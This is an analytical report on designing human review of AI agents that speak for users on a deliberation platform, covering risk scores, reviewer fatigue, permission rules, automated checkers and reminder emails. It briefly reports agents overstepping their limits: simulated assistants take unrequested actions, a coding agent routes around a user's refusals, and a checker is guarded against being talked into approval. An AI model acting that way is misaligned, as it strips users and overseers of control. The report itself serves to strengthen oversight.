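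The formula assumes that the chance of catching an error depends only on its position in the list, but a long list can put people off before they reach the first item. If adding the third output lowered the catch rate for the first from 80% to 70%, it would cause a further loss of 0.3, twice the loss it causes directly. The formula also treats errors as separate, but when six opinions rest on the same mistaken belief, the harm from that belief includes all six and anything else the agent goes on to base on it. A doubtful entry in the memory should therefore usually rank above any single opinion based on it.

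Harm is the hardest quantity to estimate. A platform can calculate part of it by recomputing the result without the user's ranking and checking whether the winner changes. In a large deliberation, one ranking rarely changes the winner, so this test alone would flag almost nothing for review. But agents that share a language model tend to err in the same direction, so a hundred errors that are harmless individually can change the winner together. Users may also mind having a false view published under their name, even if it doesn't affect the result. It seems sensible to ask them at the outset which topics they care about most and give outputs on those topics a higher *L*.

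*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of calculation for agents that carry out long tasks. The researchers watched eight people supervise agents that booked trips, edited images and processed invoices. When the result was wrong, people typically went back through the steps from the beginning, found the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. A single check at the end therefore wastes a lot of time when an early step goes wrong. Checking after every step avoids the repeated work but takes so long that one participant said they would rather do the task themselves. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time.

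They then tested it with 48 participants. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment did not include a check at every step, so it shows that one check was too few, but not that the model found the best number. Participants were also present throughout, and the model is based on the assumption that every error eventually gets fixed. On a deliberation platform, an error that nobody sees stays, so the rule above needs a term for harm as well as one for time.

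### Habermolt's risk score and its blind spot

Habermolt's weekly email, which also serves as its reminder, already selects what to show the user for review. Low and colleagues explain that the language model picks the headline action by scoring each unreviewed action against the user's stored memory.

The risk score estimates the rule's *p*, the chance that an opinion is wrong. The platform does not multiply the score by the harm (*L*) or apply a cut-off, so a trivial error can rank above a serious one. The Habermolt paper illustrates the interview stage with a user comparing bananas and blueberries. Suppose that user's agent writes an opinion about fruit with a 60% chance of being wrong and an *L* of 1, and another about banning social media for children with a 30% chance of being wrong and an *L* of 10. The risk score ranks the fruit opinion first, although its expected harm is 0.6 and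 the social media opinion's is 3.

Comparing outputs with the memory can still reveal opinions that contradict it, state a tentative view as a firm one, or take a position on a subject it doesn't mention. Habermolt's few active reviewers corrected overstated views, among other things, so a score that detects overstatement is useful.

The weakness is that the risk score compares outputs with the agent's memory, which may be wrong or out of date. Suppose a user tells her agent that she supports nuclear power but worries about the waste, and the agent saves only the worry. If it later writes an opinion against nuclear power, the opinion gets a low risk score because it agrees with the memory. The more closely the agent follows the faulty memory, the lower the score. The same happens if the agent recorded her view correctly but she has since changed her mind. In either case, the opinion ends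 up near the bottom of the list, and with one headline a week and a steady supply of new outputs, she may never see it.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, describes a partial solution to a related problem. The model that checks each action receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's prose. The engineers removed the prose so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision. In tests, the checker did worse when it also received this prose and the results of earlier actions. Habermolt's score, by contrast, depends on a memory that the agent wrote. With users' permission, a platform could keep what they said in their interviews and compare opinions with that instead. This would catch the nuclear opinion in the first case, where the agent saved only half of what she said. It would not help in the second,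 because her old words no longer describe her view.

Detecting changed views requires a different kind of evidence. One option is to raise *p* as the relevant part of the memory gets older, and to raise it faster for subjects in the news. This requires dated entries, which Habermolt's single free-text document does not provide. It also requires some idea of how quickly people change their minds. Habermolt can't provide this because, as Low and colleagues note, when a user revises an opinion, the platform can't tell whether the agent made an error or the user had changed their mind.

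Any ranking also tends to hide errors in the scores behind it. If users see only the highest-scoring outputs, the platform gets no feedback on the low-scoring ones and can't detect that its estimates are wrong. Occasionally adding a randomly chosen output would reveal these errors. The section on measurement covers such audits further.

### Adjusting to a tired reviewer

The rule depends on the chance that a user catches an error, which can change during a sitting. Researchers have studied a similar problem called "learning to defer", where a system decides whether to answer each case or pass it to a human expert. Most learning-to-defer methods assume that the expert is equally accurate all day.

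Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert's accuracy as changing over a session. It rises while the expert warms up, then falls, slowly at first and then steeply, towards a minimum. In one of their example settings, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and can fall to 50%. Over a session of 100 cases, this gives an accuracy of about 92% after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. If an AI system is right 75% of the time, the expert is the better choice for an average case until about the 48th, and the AI is better from then on.

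Only the cases that reach the expert add to the workload, so passing on an easy case now makes the expert less accurate on a hard one later. The system therefore has to save the expert for cases where human judgement adds most. It learns to do this by trial and error, within limits on how much of the work may go to the expert. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy stays constant. However, every human answer was simulated, and the simulated experts tired along the same type of curve that the system had trained on. The results show that a system can exploit a known pattern of fatigue, but not that real reviewers follow that pattern.

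*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that adjusts when an expert's accuracy changes, without assuming that the change follows a particular curve. It can use a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. Most of the experts in the study were simulated too, including the radiologist and the hate speech moderator. One test replayed the actual answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. The system scored 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than a method that ignored time, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. The researchers did not test it with practising clinicians or moderators.

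A side finding may be more useful to designers of review pages. In the same image data, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

These methods apply only partly to reviewing agents. When a radiologist tires, an AI system can read the next X-ray because it has a fair chance of finding the correct reading. But no system can decide for users what they think, so when a user tires, the platform can only stop asking and save the item for another day. The methods also must be trained on cases in which someone established whether the expert was right, and a platform seldom has this information about its users' beliefs unless it planted the error.

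A user who reviews one item a week hardly tires within a sitting, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated experts start each session fresh. Their fatigue curve matters more for a user who returns after two months to a backlog of thirty outputs. It suggests showing the most important outputs first and offering an early place to stop. It does not describe how users more slowly lose interest when they receive a similar email every Monday.

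### Actions, plans, batches and standing rules

A platform can ask the user to review a single output, a batch of related outputs, a plan before the agent acts, or a standing rule for future cases. When each review covers more, the user makes fewer decisions, but each careless one does more damage.

Claude Code's figures suggest that people engage more with plans than with single actions. Plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms of what the user wants, which is easier to judge than a shell command. The 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch, because people also reject plans to refine them. The tester study doesn't measure this either, because it planted dangerous commands, not faulty plans. On a deliberation platform, the equivalent of a plan would be a short statement of the position the agent intends to take and the discussions it intends to join.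 The natural time to show it is at the end of an interview, while the user is still there.

Reviewing outputs in batches suits errors with a common cause. If an agent has based six opinions on one belief, the platform can show the user that belief with two or three of the opinions and ask about them together. The examples help because a belief on its own can be too vague to reject. Few people would object to "values personal freedom", but some might object to an opinion against seat-belt laws that the agent derived from it. In Zhou and colleagues' intermediate checks, the participant also confirms several steps at once.

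Whatever unit the user reviews, the platform needs to record what a refusal covers. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. A user who withdraws an opinion on social media bans may dislike the wording, hold the opposite view, or not want the agent to discuss children at all. If the platform records only the withdrawal, the agent may write much the same thing in the next deliberation.

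Standing rules look like the most efficient unit to review, because one decision can settle hundreds of cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

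One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Those who reviewed only the actions the model referred to them blocked 53.9%, and those who had set rules blocked about 40%. The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the assistant later asked, this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, but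 still reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

It is unclear why people approved more after setting rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Some may also have wanted what they approved, since a traveller can be glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight, and 88% of the people who reviewed every action by hand allowed it. The comparison is also limited because Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model-referral group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

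The group with model referrals made 10 decisions instead of 18, and seven of those 10 were about actions that nobody had requested, yet it caught no more of these actions than the group that saw everything. This suggests that selection mainly saves time, and that removing harmless items does not by itself make people examine the rest more closely. However, participants spent only about two minutes on these decisions, in a session that averaged about 11 minutes, so there may have been little fatigue for a shorter list to prevent.

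Rules that people write while an agent keeps interrupting them are often too broad. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. In contrast, Yan's participants wrote their rules before the interruptions began and mostly declined to commit themselves.

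"Ask" is even less useful when the user is absent, because the agent must either wait, which amounts to "never" until the user returns, or go ahead, which amounts to "allow". A firm limit such as "never state my views on religion" works even if the user doesn't return. Yan's participants were most willing to set such limits on private data, where 10 of 35 chose "never", compared with six "never" rules across the other three categories combined. A platform could therefore ask new users which subjects are off limits and leave everything else to review. On those other subjects, users will usually spend their time better reviewing the underlying belief with examples than reviewing opinions one by one, although an opinion in a deliberation with real consequences should be shown separately.

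### What an automated check can take over

In Anthropic's tester study, human review added almost nothing to an automated check for dangerous commands. The check stopped 89% of them, while people stopped 13.6%. Testers caught only six of the 116 that the check missed. A model can recognise a command that wipes a production database without knowing anything about the user, so a distracted person has little to contribute.

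Checks do less well when the answer depends on what the user wanted. In a test described in Anthropic's engineering post, the check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a set of proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but errors about what the user wants may be harder to avoid when the user has changed their mind about a subject such as nuclear power. That change may leave no trace in the conversation, whereas consent tends to leave some.

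On a deliberation platform, a check can take over finding the faults that show up in the text: opinions that contradict each other, claims with no basis in the memory, private details the user would not want published, and rankings that favour a statement the agent rejects in its own opinion. It could also have detected that many agents in one Habermolt deliberation opened with the same stock phrase, which no individual user was in a position to see.

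The platform can then handle these faults without involving the user. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A deliberation agent could likewise rewrite an opinion that claims more than the memory supports, or withdraw one that the memory doesn't support at all.

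False alarms do little harm under this arrangement, so the check can be stricter. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage that wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses because a coding agent that stops for every false alarm is hard to use. Nobody is waiting for a deliberation agent to finish its paragraph, so a platform can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

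Once the check has removed the faults it can find, most of the remaining errors will be consistent with the memory, so further comparison with it will not expose them. The platform has to use other criteria to choose which of these outputs the user should review: how much the user cares about the subject, how old the relevant memory is, how many outputs depend on it, and whether it came from the user's own words or from the agent's summary. The user then has to decide whether they still hold the view, which no automated check can determine for them.

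## Reminders: content, timing and frequency

Choosing the right output to show doesn't help if the user never opens the page. Habermolt emails its users every week, so it has no weeks without an email for comparison and can't tell how many returning users would have come back anyway. Designers need that number before they change the reminder, because a new subject line can look successful if it went to people who were already about to visit.

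### Separating a reminder's effect from habit

Suppose a platform emails 100 users every Monday and 24 of them review something within two days. If 20 of the 24 check on their agent early every week anyway, the email brought back only four people. Comparing users who opened the email with users who ignored it would not reveal this, because people who like the platform are more likely both to open its emails and to visit it.

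A micro-randomised trial can measure the effect of a reminder email. Each Monday, the platform randomly decides, separately for each user, whether to send the email, then records whether that user reviews anything in the next two days. People with a Monday habit return with or without an email, so they raise the return rate equally in both cases. In the example, about 24% of users would return in weeks with an email and 20% in weeks without one, so the effect of the email is four percentage points.

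An ordinary randomised trial, which assigns each person once to get reminders or go without, would also balance habits between the groups. But repeating the random assignment lets researchers see whether the effect changes over time, and whether it depends on circumstances that vary from day to day, such as whether the person has already used the app (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2020, *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*).

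Comparing weeks with and without an email can miss slow effects, though. If the emails gradually get a user into the habit of visiting every week, the user will also visit in weeks without an email, and the comparison won't credit those visits to the emails. To find out whether weekly emails work better than monthly ones over a year, the platform would have to assign different users to each schedule and compare them.

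### Three trials of health apps

Drink Less is a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 350 new users over their first 30 days. At 8 pm each day, the app sent each user the standard request to fill in their mood and drinks diary (30% of the time), one of 30 new messages about how the app could help them (30%), or nothing (40%).

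Users opened the app within the next hour on 3.6% of evenings without a message and about 13% of evenings with one. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier use that day, the researchers estimated that a message made opening the app 3.5 times as likely. The new messages did no better than the standard one.

The effect looks much smaller over a full day. Users opened the app within 24 hours on 28% of days without a message and about 35% of days with one, roughly 1.3 times as often. Every 100 messages added nine openings in the first hour but fewer than seven over the whole day. This suggests that about a quarter of the first-hour gain came from people who would have opened the app later anyway. A platform that judged its reminders by immediate clicks would overestimate their effect in the same way.

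The trial doesn't show whether the messages became less effective over time. The best estimate is that the effect shrank by 0.7% a day, but the data are compatible with anything from a halving over the month to an increase of about 40%. The trial also doesn't show whether reminders keep people using the app for longer. Bell and colleagues followed two more groups, one that got a standard message every day at 11 am and one that got none. The median time before users stopped opening the app for at least a week was 11 days with either kind of reminder and seven days without. Reminders may have helped, but the two extra groups had only about 100 people each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

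*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) used a longer window and a more demanding outcome. The researchers studied 1,255 users of JOOL, a workplace well-being app, over 89 days. Each day, the app randomly sent each user either one message or none, at one of six possible times. The messages drew on what the user had recorded, so someone who reported low energy might get a tip about meditation. The researchers then checked whether the user rated their sleep, energy, eating and so on in the app within 24 hours.

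A message made this 3.9% more likely, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 8%. Bidargaddi and colleagues had expected the effect to fade over the 12 weeks, but found no sign that it did. The estimated effect was larger at weekends (8.7%) than on weekdays (2.5%), and largest at 12:30 pm on weekend days (11.8%). The weekend difference could be due to chance, and the researchers presented the time-of-day results as exploratory. A platform could reasonably try weekend lunchtimes first, but should test them on its own users, who may not be office workers.

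The JOOL study excluded 62% of the 3,300 people who had the app installed because they had not enabled its notifications. That share matters to a designer at least as much as the 3.9%, which describes the effect of a message only on the minority who could receive one.

A trial from January 2026 followed people for longer and measured what they did outside the app. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 287 people with high blood pressure over six months. Four times a day, the app had a 25% chance of sending a message. Half the messages encouraged walking and half encouraged choosing food with less salt. Smartwatches and phones counted steps over the next hour, and participants recorded their lower-salt choices in the app.

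The messages did not detectably change walking or food choices. People took about 1% more steps after a walking message (range 2% fewer to 4% more), and they recorded slightly fewer lower-salt choices after a food message, a difference that could be due to chance. But the food messages nearly doubled the chance that people used the app within the hour and more than doubled their searches for low-salt foods. Both effects were largest at the start and shrank over the six months, but never disappeared. Golbus and colleagues call this part exploratory because they added the app-use measures after planning the trial, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

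### Opening the app and doing the task

The hypertension messages would have looked like a success if app use had been the only measure. Judging a review reminder by clicks on the email would be a similar mistake, because a user can follow the link, glance at an opinion and close the page without deciding whether it represents them. The outcome to record is whether the user approves, edits or withdraws an output, though even an approval may be careless.

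The hypertension result may understate how useful such messages can be. Participants already walked about 7,400 steps a day, which left less room for improvement, and they may have chosen better food without recording it. The app, smartwatch and messages together did improve both activity and salt intake over six months compared with a control group. The messages may have helped by bringing people to the app, where goals and feedback slowly changed their habits, and measurements from the hour after a message would have missed that effect.

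A reminder to review is easier to act on than a reminder to walk because the user can do the task on the page the reminder links to. They only have to read four sentences and press a button, rather than get out of a chair. JOOL went further by requiring users to complete their ratings whenever they opened the app. A deliberation platform can do a milder version of this by linking straight to the output to be reviewed, as Habermolt does, instead of to a home page where the user has to look for it.

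### When people learn what software has done in their name

None of the health apps told users about something that software had done on their behalf. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) describes a field study that told 23 Android users how apps on their phones had been reading their location, contacts, calendars and call logs, mostly without their noticing. The participants could inspect and restrict this activity, much as a user can inspect and correct an agent.

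The study had three phases. In the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. At the start of the second week, they gave participants a permission manager called AppOps and announced it by email and text message. In the last eight days, participants also got a daily message at a random time between 11 am and 8 pm. Each message showed how often apps had read one kind of data and named three of those apps. Participants could open the settings, ask for more detail, or choose to keep sharing.

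Given the controls and a single announcement, 22 of the 23 participants reviewed their permissions, and 15 of them imposed 272 restrictions in total. Most of this happened early. On the third day, 39% of participants opened the permission manager, but over the following days the share ranged from 4% to 22%. Spice (2015) says in *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, that participants stopped making changes after the first few days.

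Once the daily messages began, participants went back to review their permissions 69 times and added 122 restrictions, 95 of them in direct response to a message. Five people who had restricted nothing in the second week now added restrictions. The controls therefore account for most of the restrictions, while the messages explain most of the continued attention. A designer who launches a good correction page with an announcement can expect a similar burst of activity, but it isn't a reliable forecast of how many people will come in the third month.

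This division is approximate. Everyone got the daily messages, so no group kept the controls for another eight days without the messages. The announcement was also a reminder, so the second week does not show the effect of the controls alone. Participants were paid and knew they were in a study. Restricting an app is also easier than correcting an agent, because it takes one tap and doesn't require people to work out their views on a subject like nuclear power.

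Still, the study suggests what a reminder should contain. All eight interviewed participants said that the numbers had caught their attention, and people were more likely to open their settings when apps had read their data more often. The new Drink Less messages made general claims about the app's usefulness and contained no such specific information. Specific information may therefore make reminders more effective, but this is a guess, because neither study compared a specific message with a general one about the same activity. It would be easy to test. For example, a review email could state that the agent has told six deliberations that its user opposes nuclear power. If that were wrong, the user could spot the error before clicking anything.

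People also corrected more than the message mentioned. Of the 95 restrictions that followed directly from a message, 68% concerned a different kind of data from the one in the message. AppOps helped by showing all of an app's permissions when the user selected it. For a deliberation platform, this means the choice of headline item matters a little less, provided that the page also shows related outputs.

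The researchers wanted people to open their settings, so their messages highlighted that option and worded the alternative to emphasise what the person would continue to give away. It would be a mistake to copy this in a review email, because presenting correction as the responsible choice might lead users to change opinions that were accurate. The email should encourage users to look without steering them towards either approving or correcting what they see.

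### Bad moments and worn-out messages

Of the 125 messages in the location study, participants opened the settings after 53, chose to keep sharing after 31, and ignored 41. Only 17 messages led to a restriction within ten minutes. Some participants appeared to consent just to get rid of the message. One chose to keep sharing because she was at work, and said she would otherwise have changed the setting. Another dismissed a message that covered the screen of his running app.

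A platform that offers only "approve" and "correct" will collect approvals of this kind. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest adding a "remind me later" button and letting people set the time, frequency and form of the message. Some participants liked daily messages, while others wanted weekly ones or a particular evening. The researchers were unsure how many people would bother with such settings. A deliberation platform could avoid the problem by asking for a convenient day and time at the end of the first interview, when the user is already answering questions.

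Repetition also seemed to weaken the messages. They covered each kind of data twice, four days apart, and participants opened their settings after 23 of 41 first messages but only 11 of 41 second ones. Boredom could explain the drop, but many people had also already made the changes they wanted, and the second message covered about four days of activity instead of two weeks, so its numbers were smaller and less alarming.

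The health trials leave it unclear how quickly reminders lose their effect. In the hypertension trial, messages were followed by less and less app use over six months, while the effect of messages in the JOOL trial held steady for 12 weeks. JOOL varied its messages and sent them less often to inactive people, which may have helped, but the trials differ in too many other ways to tell.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, has far more data on this problem. It has released records of 200 million practice reminders sent over 35 days, showing whether each person responded within two hours. The company used to pick reminders at random from a pool of templates. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* describes the system Yancey and Settles built to choose better ones.

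A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, learns from the results which ones do best, and occasionally tries the others in case one of them is better. An ordinary version would find the most effective message and send it nearly every day, so the message would soon become stale. Some messages are also unsuitable at times, since praise for a seven-day streak makes no sense to someone who has just broken one. Yancey and Settles designed their algorithm to handle both problems, which they call novelty effects and conditional eligibility.

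A platform can account for staleness by subtracting a recency penalty from a message's score after the user has seen it. The penalty shrinks over time. Suppose that, when fresh, message A brings back five extra users per 100 and message B brings back four. The penalty is three points when a message goes out and halves every week. If the platform sends A this week, A will score 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 next week, so it sends B. The week after that, A is back up to 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 and B is down to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so it sends A again. These numbers are invented, and a platform would have to estimate its own.

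Review emails vary somewhat already, because each one concerns something new that the agent has done. But if every subject line is "Your agent has been busy this week", the user may stop reading before reaching the new part. Putting the agent's actual claim in the subject line takes no extra effort and makes each one different.

### What it costs when people unsubscribe

Reminders have drawbacks that a platform can easily overlook because email is so cheap to send. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) measured these drawbacks with the Danish charity DanChurchAid. In their first experiment, 17,391 past donors got an email asking for a donation within ten days. A random half were also due to get a reminder a week later if they had neither donated nor unsubscribed.

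The share who gave rose from 0.35% to 0.53%, and the share who unsubscribed rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. The reminder brought 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscriptions, or about eight unsubscriptions for each extra donor. The increase in donors falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the increase in unsubscriptions easily meets it.

Damgaard and Gravert estimate that the reminder still earned the charity about $0.18 per recipient after allowing for lost future donations. People who unsubscribed had tended to give less than those who stayed, and some kept giving through other channels. The estimated cost to a recipient who did not give was about $2.35, in annoyance, guilt and time. This figure is much less certain than the counts, because it comes from a model of how people decide whether to stay on a mailing list and depends on how far ahead they look.

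An unsubscription hurts a deliberation platform more than it hurts a charity, which loses some money when a donor leaves its mailing list. After a user unsubscribes from review emails, their agent can keep writing opinions, but the platform has lost its main way of getting the user to check them.

How often people expect to be emailed also affects whether they unsubscribe. In a second experiment, Damgaard and Gravert emailed about 43,500 past donors. They told one group that the charity usually wrote once a month, and another that it would write only once in the next three months. The promise cut unsubscriptions from 0.49% to 0.30% and had no effect on donations. A review email could include a similar one-sentence promise.

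Unsubscriptions were much rarer in this experiment than in the first. The charity had rarely emailed these donors before the first experiment. By the second, two years later, many of those who disliked its emails had probably unsubscribed. A new platform should therefore expect the most unsubscriptions early, before it has learned how often to write. Starting with few emails and increasing the number later would be safer than the reverse.

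A platform that tracks only its unsubscription rate will miss people who silence notifications on their phone or let the emails pile up unread. *Is now a good time?* describes a system that O'Brien, Wu and colleagues built at Twitter to learn when to send notifications, partly because sending too many leads people to turn them off. In an experiment on the live service, the system improved user retention.

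### How often to send

These costs and benefits fit into a simple rule. Let *b* be the number of extra returns that one more email brings per recipient, *u* the chance that the email makes the recipient unsubscribe, and *L* the number of future returns lost when someone does. The email is worth sending if

*b* > *u* × *L*

Suppose a subscriber would get 50 more weekly emails, each bringing 0.05 extra returns. If they unsubscribe, the platform loses 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 returns. The platform is considering a second email each week, which would bring 0.02 extra returns per recipient. If 0.2% of recipients unsubscribe because of it, the expected loss is 0.002 × 2.5 = 0.005 returns per recipient, less than the 0.02 gained. At 1%, the loss is 0.025, which exceeds the gain. The email increases total returns only if fewer than 0.02 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8% of recipients unsubscribe because of it.

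The Danish figures fall on both sides of that line. The reminder in the first experiment raised unsubscriptions by about 1.5 percentage points, which would lose 0.038 returns in this example, nearly twice what the email gains. At the second experiment's 0.49%, the loss would be only 0.012. The same email can therefore be a mistake for a new list and worthwhile for one whose members are used to hearing from the platform.

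By the same rule, the platform would do better to keep emailing monthly than to promise fewer emails, even though the promise cuts unsubscriptions by more than a third. Three monthly emails with an unsubscription rate of 0.49% bring a net gain of about 0.023 returns per user, against about 0.013 for a single email with a rate of 0.30%. The single email does better if each email brings fewer than about 0.015 extra returns, which could easily happen once users have seen a dozen of them.

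Designers can badly overestimate *b* if they count every return that follows an email. In the Drink Less trial, users opened the app on 35% of the days when they got a message, but they would have opened it on 28% of those days anyway. Crediting the message with 0.35 openings instead of 0.07 would make it look five times as effective and could lead designers to send far too many. The micro-randomised trial gives the right number. *L* is harder to estimate because it varies between users and requires following them for months. Someone who hasn't responded to an email in a year has few future returns to lose, but emailing them probably brings few returns too.

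JOOL based the frequency of its messages on how long each person had been inactive. It made a decision about messaging every two days for people who had been away for two to nine days, every six days for those away for 10 to 29, and every 15 days for anyone away longer. This makes sense for a health app, because inactive people are the most likely to find another message annoying. On a deliberation platform, they also have the most unreviewed outputs, so writing to them less often leaves more errors uncorrected. A platform that sends fewer emails to inactive users should also consider reducing what their agents do, as the next section discusses.

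### Digests, prompts during a visit and urgent alerts

A weekly digest, a prompt during a visit and an urgent alert reach users in different situations, so designers will probably want to use all three.

The digest is the default for absent users. It replaces several messages with one, which can greatly reduce unsubscribes. Suppose an agent produces five outputs a week and each email causes 0.2% of recipients to unsubscribe. Over 50 weeks, a weekly digest would lose about 10% of subscribers, while a separate email for each output would lose about 40%. The real gap may be smaller, because people who dislike email leave early and those who remain are more tolerant. But separate emails would still have to bring back many more people to make up for the lost subscribers.

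Digests delay corrections. An error occurs on average three and a half days before the next weekly email, and the delay is longer if that email features a different output. This usually does little harm on Habermolt, where every result is provisional. It matters more on a platform where a vote closes on Friday and the digest goes out the following Monday.

The choice between sending a digest by email or as a phone notification depends partly on how quickly people need to act. A notification reaches people wherever they are, including at work or on a run, and many will have disabled it. An email can wait until the evening, but people who respond to one usually do so soon. In the Danish experiments, nearly all the donations came on the day of an email or the day after, and most people who unsubscribed did so on the first day. If a user hasn't responded within two days, the platform should assume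 they won't respond to that email and wait for the next one.

A prompt during a visit needs no email and is unlikely to make the user unsubscribe. When someone comes to start a new deliberation or read a result, the page can ask them to check one existing opinion. The user is already thinking about the subject, and the answer may improve what the agent writes next. But the prompt reaches only people who are already visiting, so it increases reviews per visit without raising the return rate, the share of users who come back within a given period. It is better to show the prompt after users finish what they came to do, because an earlier one would interrupt them, as the full-screen messages did in the location study.

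An urgent alert is justified when the output could do serious harm before the next digest. For example, an agent might have published something about its user's health, or be about to cast a binding vote on a subject its memory barely covers. The frequency rule can account for such cases by giving some returns more weight. If correcting a particular error is worth five ordinary returns, an alert that brings 0.02 extra returns is worth 0.1, which is more than the loss of 0.025 from even a 1% unsubscription rate.

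The calculation works only while alerts are rare and usually right. Habermolt's risk score leaves out harm, so using it alone would trigger urgent alerts about low-stakes topics such as fruit. An alert should therefore require both a high chance of error and serious harm from waiting. The platform could also set a limit, such as one alert a month, and put anything beyond it at the top of the next digest. Users should be able to turn off the digest and keep the alerts, so that someone tired of the weekly email doesn't also lose the warning about the vote.

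## Reasons to return, and what the agent may do if nobody does

Reminders bring back a few more people, but they don't give anyone a reason to care what the agent wrote. A designer can try to supply one by raising the stakes, showing users the effect of their corrections, paying them or recognising them publicly. Only some of these make users more careful rather than just more active. Many users will stay away whatever the platform offers, so the designer must also decide how much their agents may keep doing without review.

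### When something depends on the result

Low and Duys think people won't check an agent if the result changes nothing, based on their experience running Habermolt rather than an experiment. In their Cooperative AI Foundation post, they add that revision is also hard to study in a laboratory because it requires people to care what their agent is doing. The post opens with decisions people would care about more than most questions on Habermolt, such as a tenant committee deciding on a rent increase.

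Even a binding decision may give one person little reason to return if the group is large. Suppose tenants vote on an increase that would cost each of them $600 a year, and one tenant's agent is about to vote the wrong way. Correcting that vote changes the result only if the other voters split evenly. With ten others, each equally likely to vote either way, this happens about 25% of the time, so the correction is worth about $150 to the tenant on average. With 1,000 others, the chance of a tie falls to 2.5% and the value to $15. If the others clearly lean one way, the value is much lower still.

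People also have reasons to review their agents that this calculation leaves out, such as not wanting a false view attributed to them. Still, the calculation is a reason to test the claim about stakes in small groups first. A housing association could randomly choose which of its minor questions the agents' vote will settle and which will stay advisory, tell users which are which, and compare how many review their agents in each case.

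Reviewers may be careless even when the stakes for their organisation are high. In an access review, a company asks managers to confirm that employees still need their access to particular systems. Regulators often require these reviews because unnecessary permissions give attackers more to exploit. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that about 23% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. Their estimate does not describe the company in the case study, but the gap between the two figures is very large.

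Baumer and colleagues point out that a manager who wrongly revokes access finds out quickly and is solely responsible, while a wrong approval can stay hidden and everyone who approved the same access before shares the responsibility. Users of a deliberation platform have a more personal interest in the answer, but approving a false opinion has no immediate consequences for them either.

A personal stake gives users a reason to make the right correction, not just any correction. It also brings back the people with the most to gain. If landlords check their agents more often than tenants do, the corrections will make the landlords' side of the debate more accurate and leave errors on the tenants' side uncorrected.

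### Visible effects, payment and recognition

Showing users what their corrections changed could make reviewing seem more worthwhile. Habermolt recomputes the winner after every edit, so it could report the effect immediately, but one person's ranking rarely changes the winner and the report would usually show no change. It could tell users more about how a correction affected their own agent, for example that the agent has taken the corrected position in three later deliberations.

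Showing users how far they moved the result could also make the agents less accurate. Low and Duys warn that people could push their agents towards more extreme positions to pull the outcome their way. If the page shows that stronger wording moved a statement from third place to first, users learn how to do this and may come back more often to exaggerate their views. The page should also acknowledge approvals, perhaps by showing the date the user confirmed an opinion. If only edits get a response, some users will edit opinions that were already right.

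Payment can increase the number of reviews without making them careful. The professional testers Anthropic hired missed most of the dangerous commands. In an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, 102 students reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department and were entered in a raffle for a €100 gift card. Two students approved or rejected everything, apparently without thinking. The six students who finished within six minutes averaged 77.1% on a measure of accuracy, below the 87.2% they would have scored by leaving every permission unchanged. Across the whole group, however, time spent did not predict accuracy.

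Neither study compared paid with unpaid reviewers, so neither measures the effect of payment. Comparing experience-sampling studies that pay different amounts wouldn't isolate that effect either, since those that pay more may also require more work from participants.

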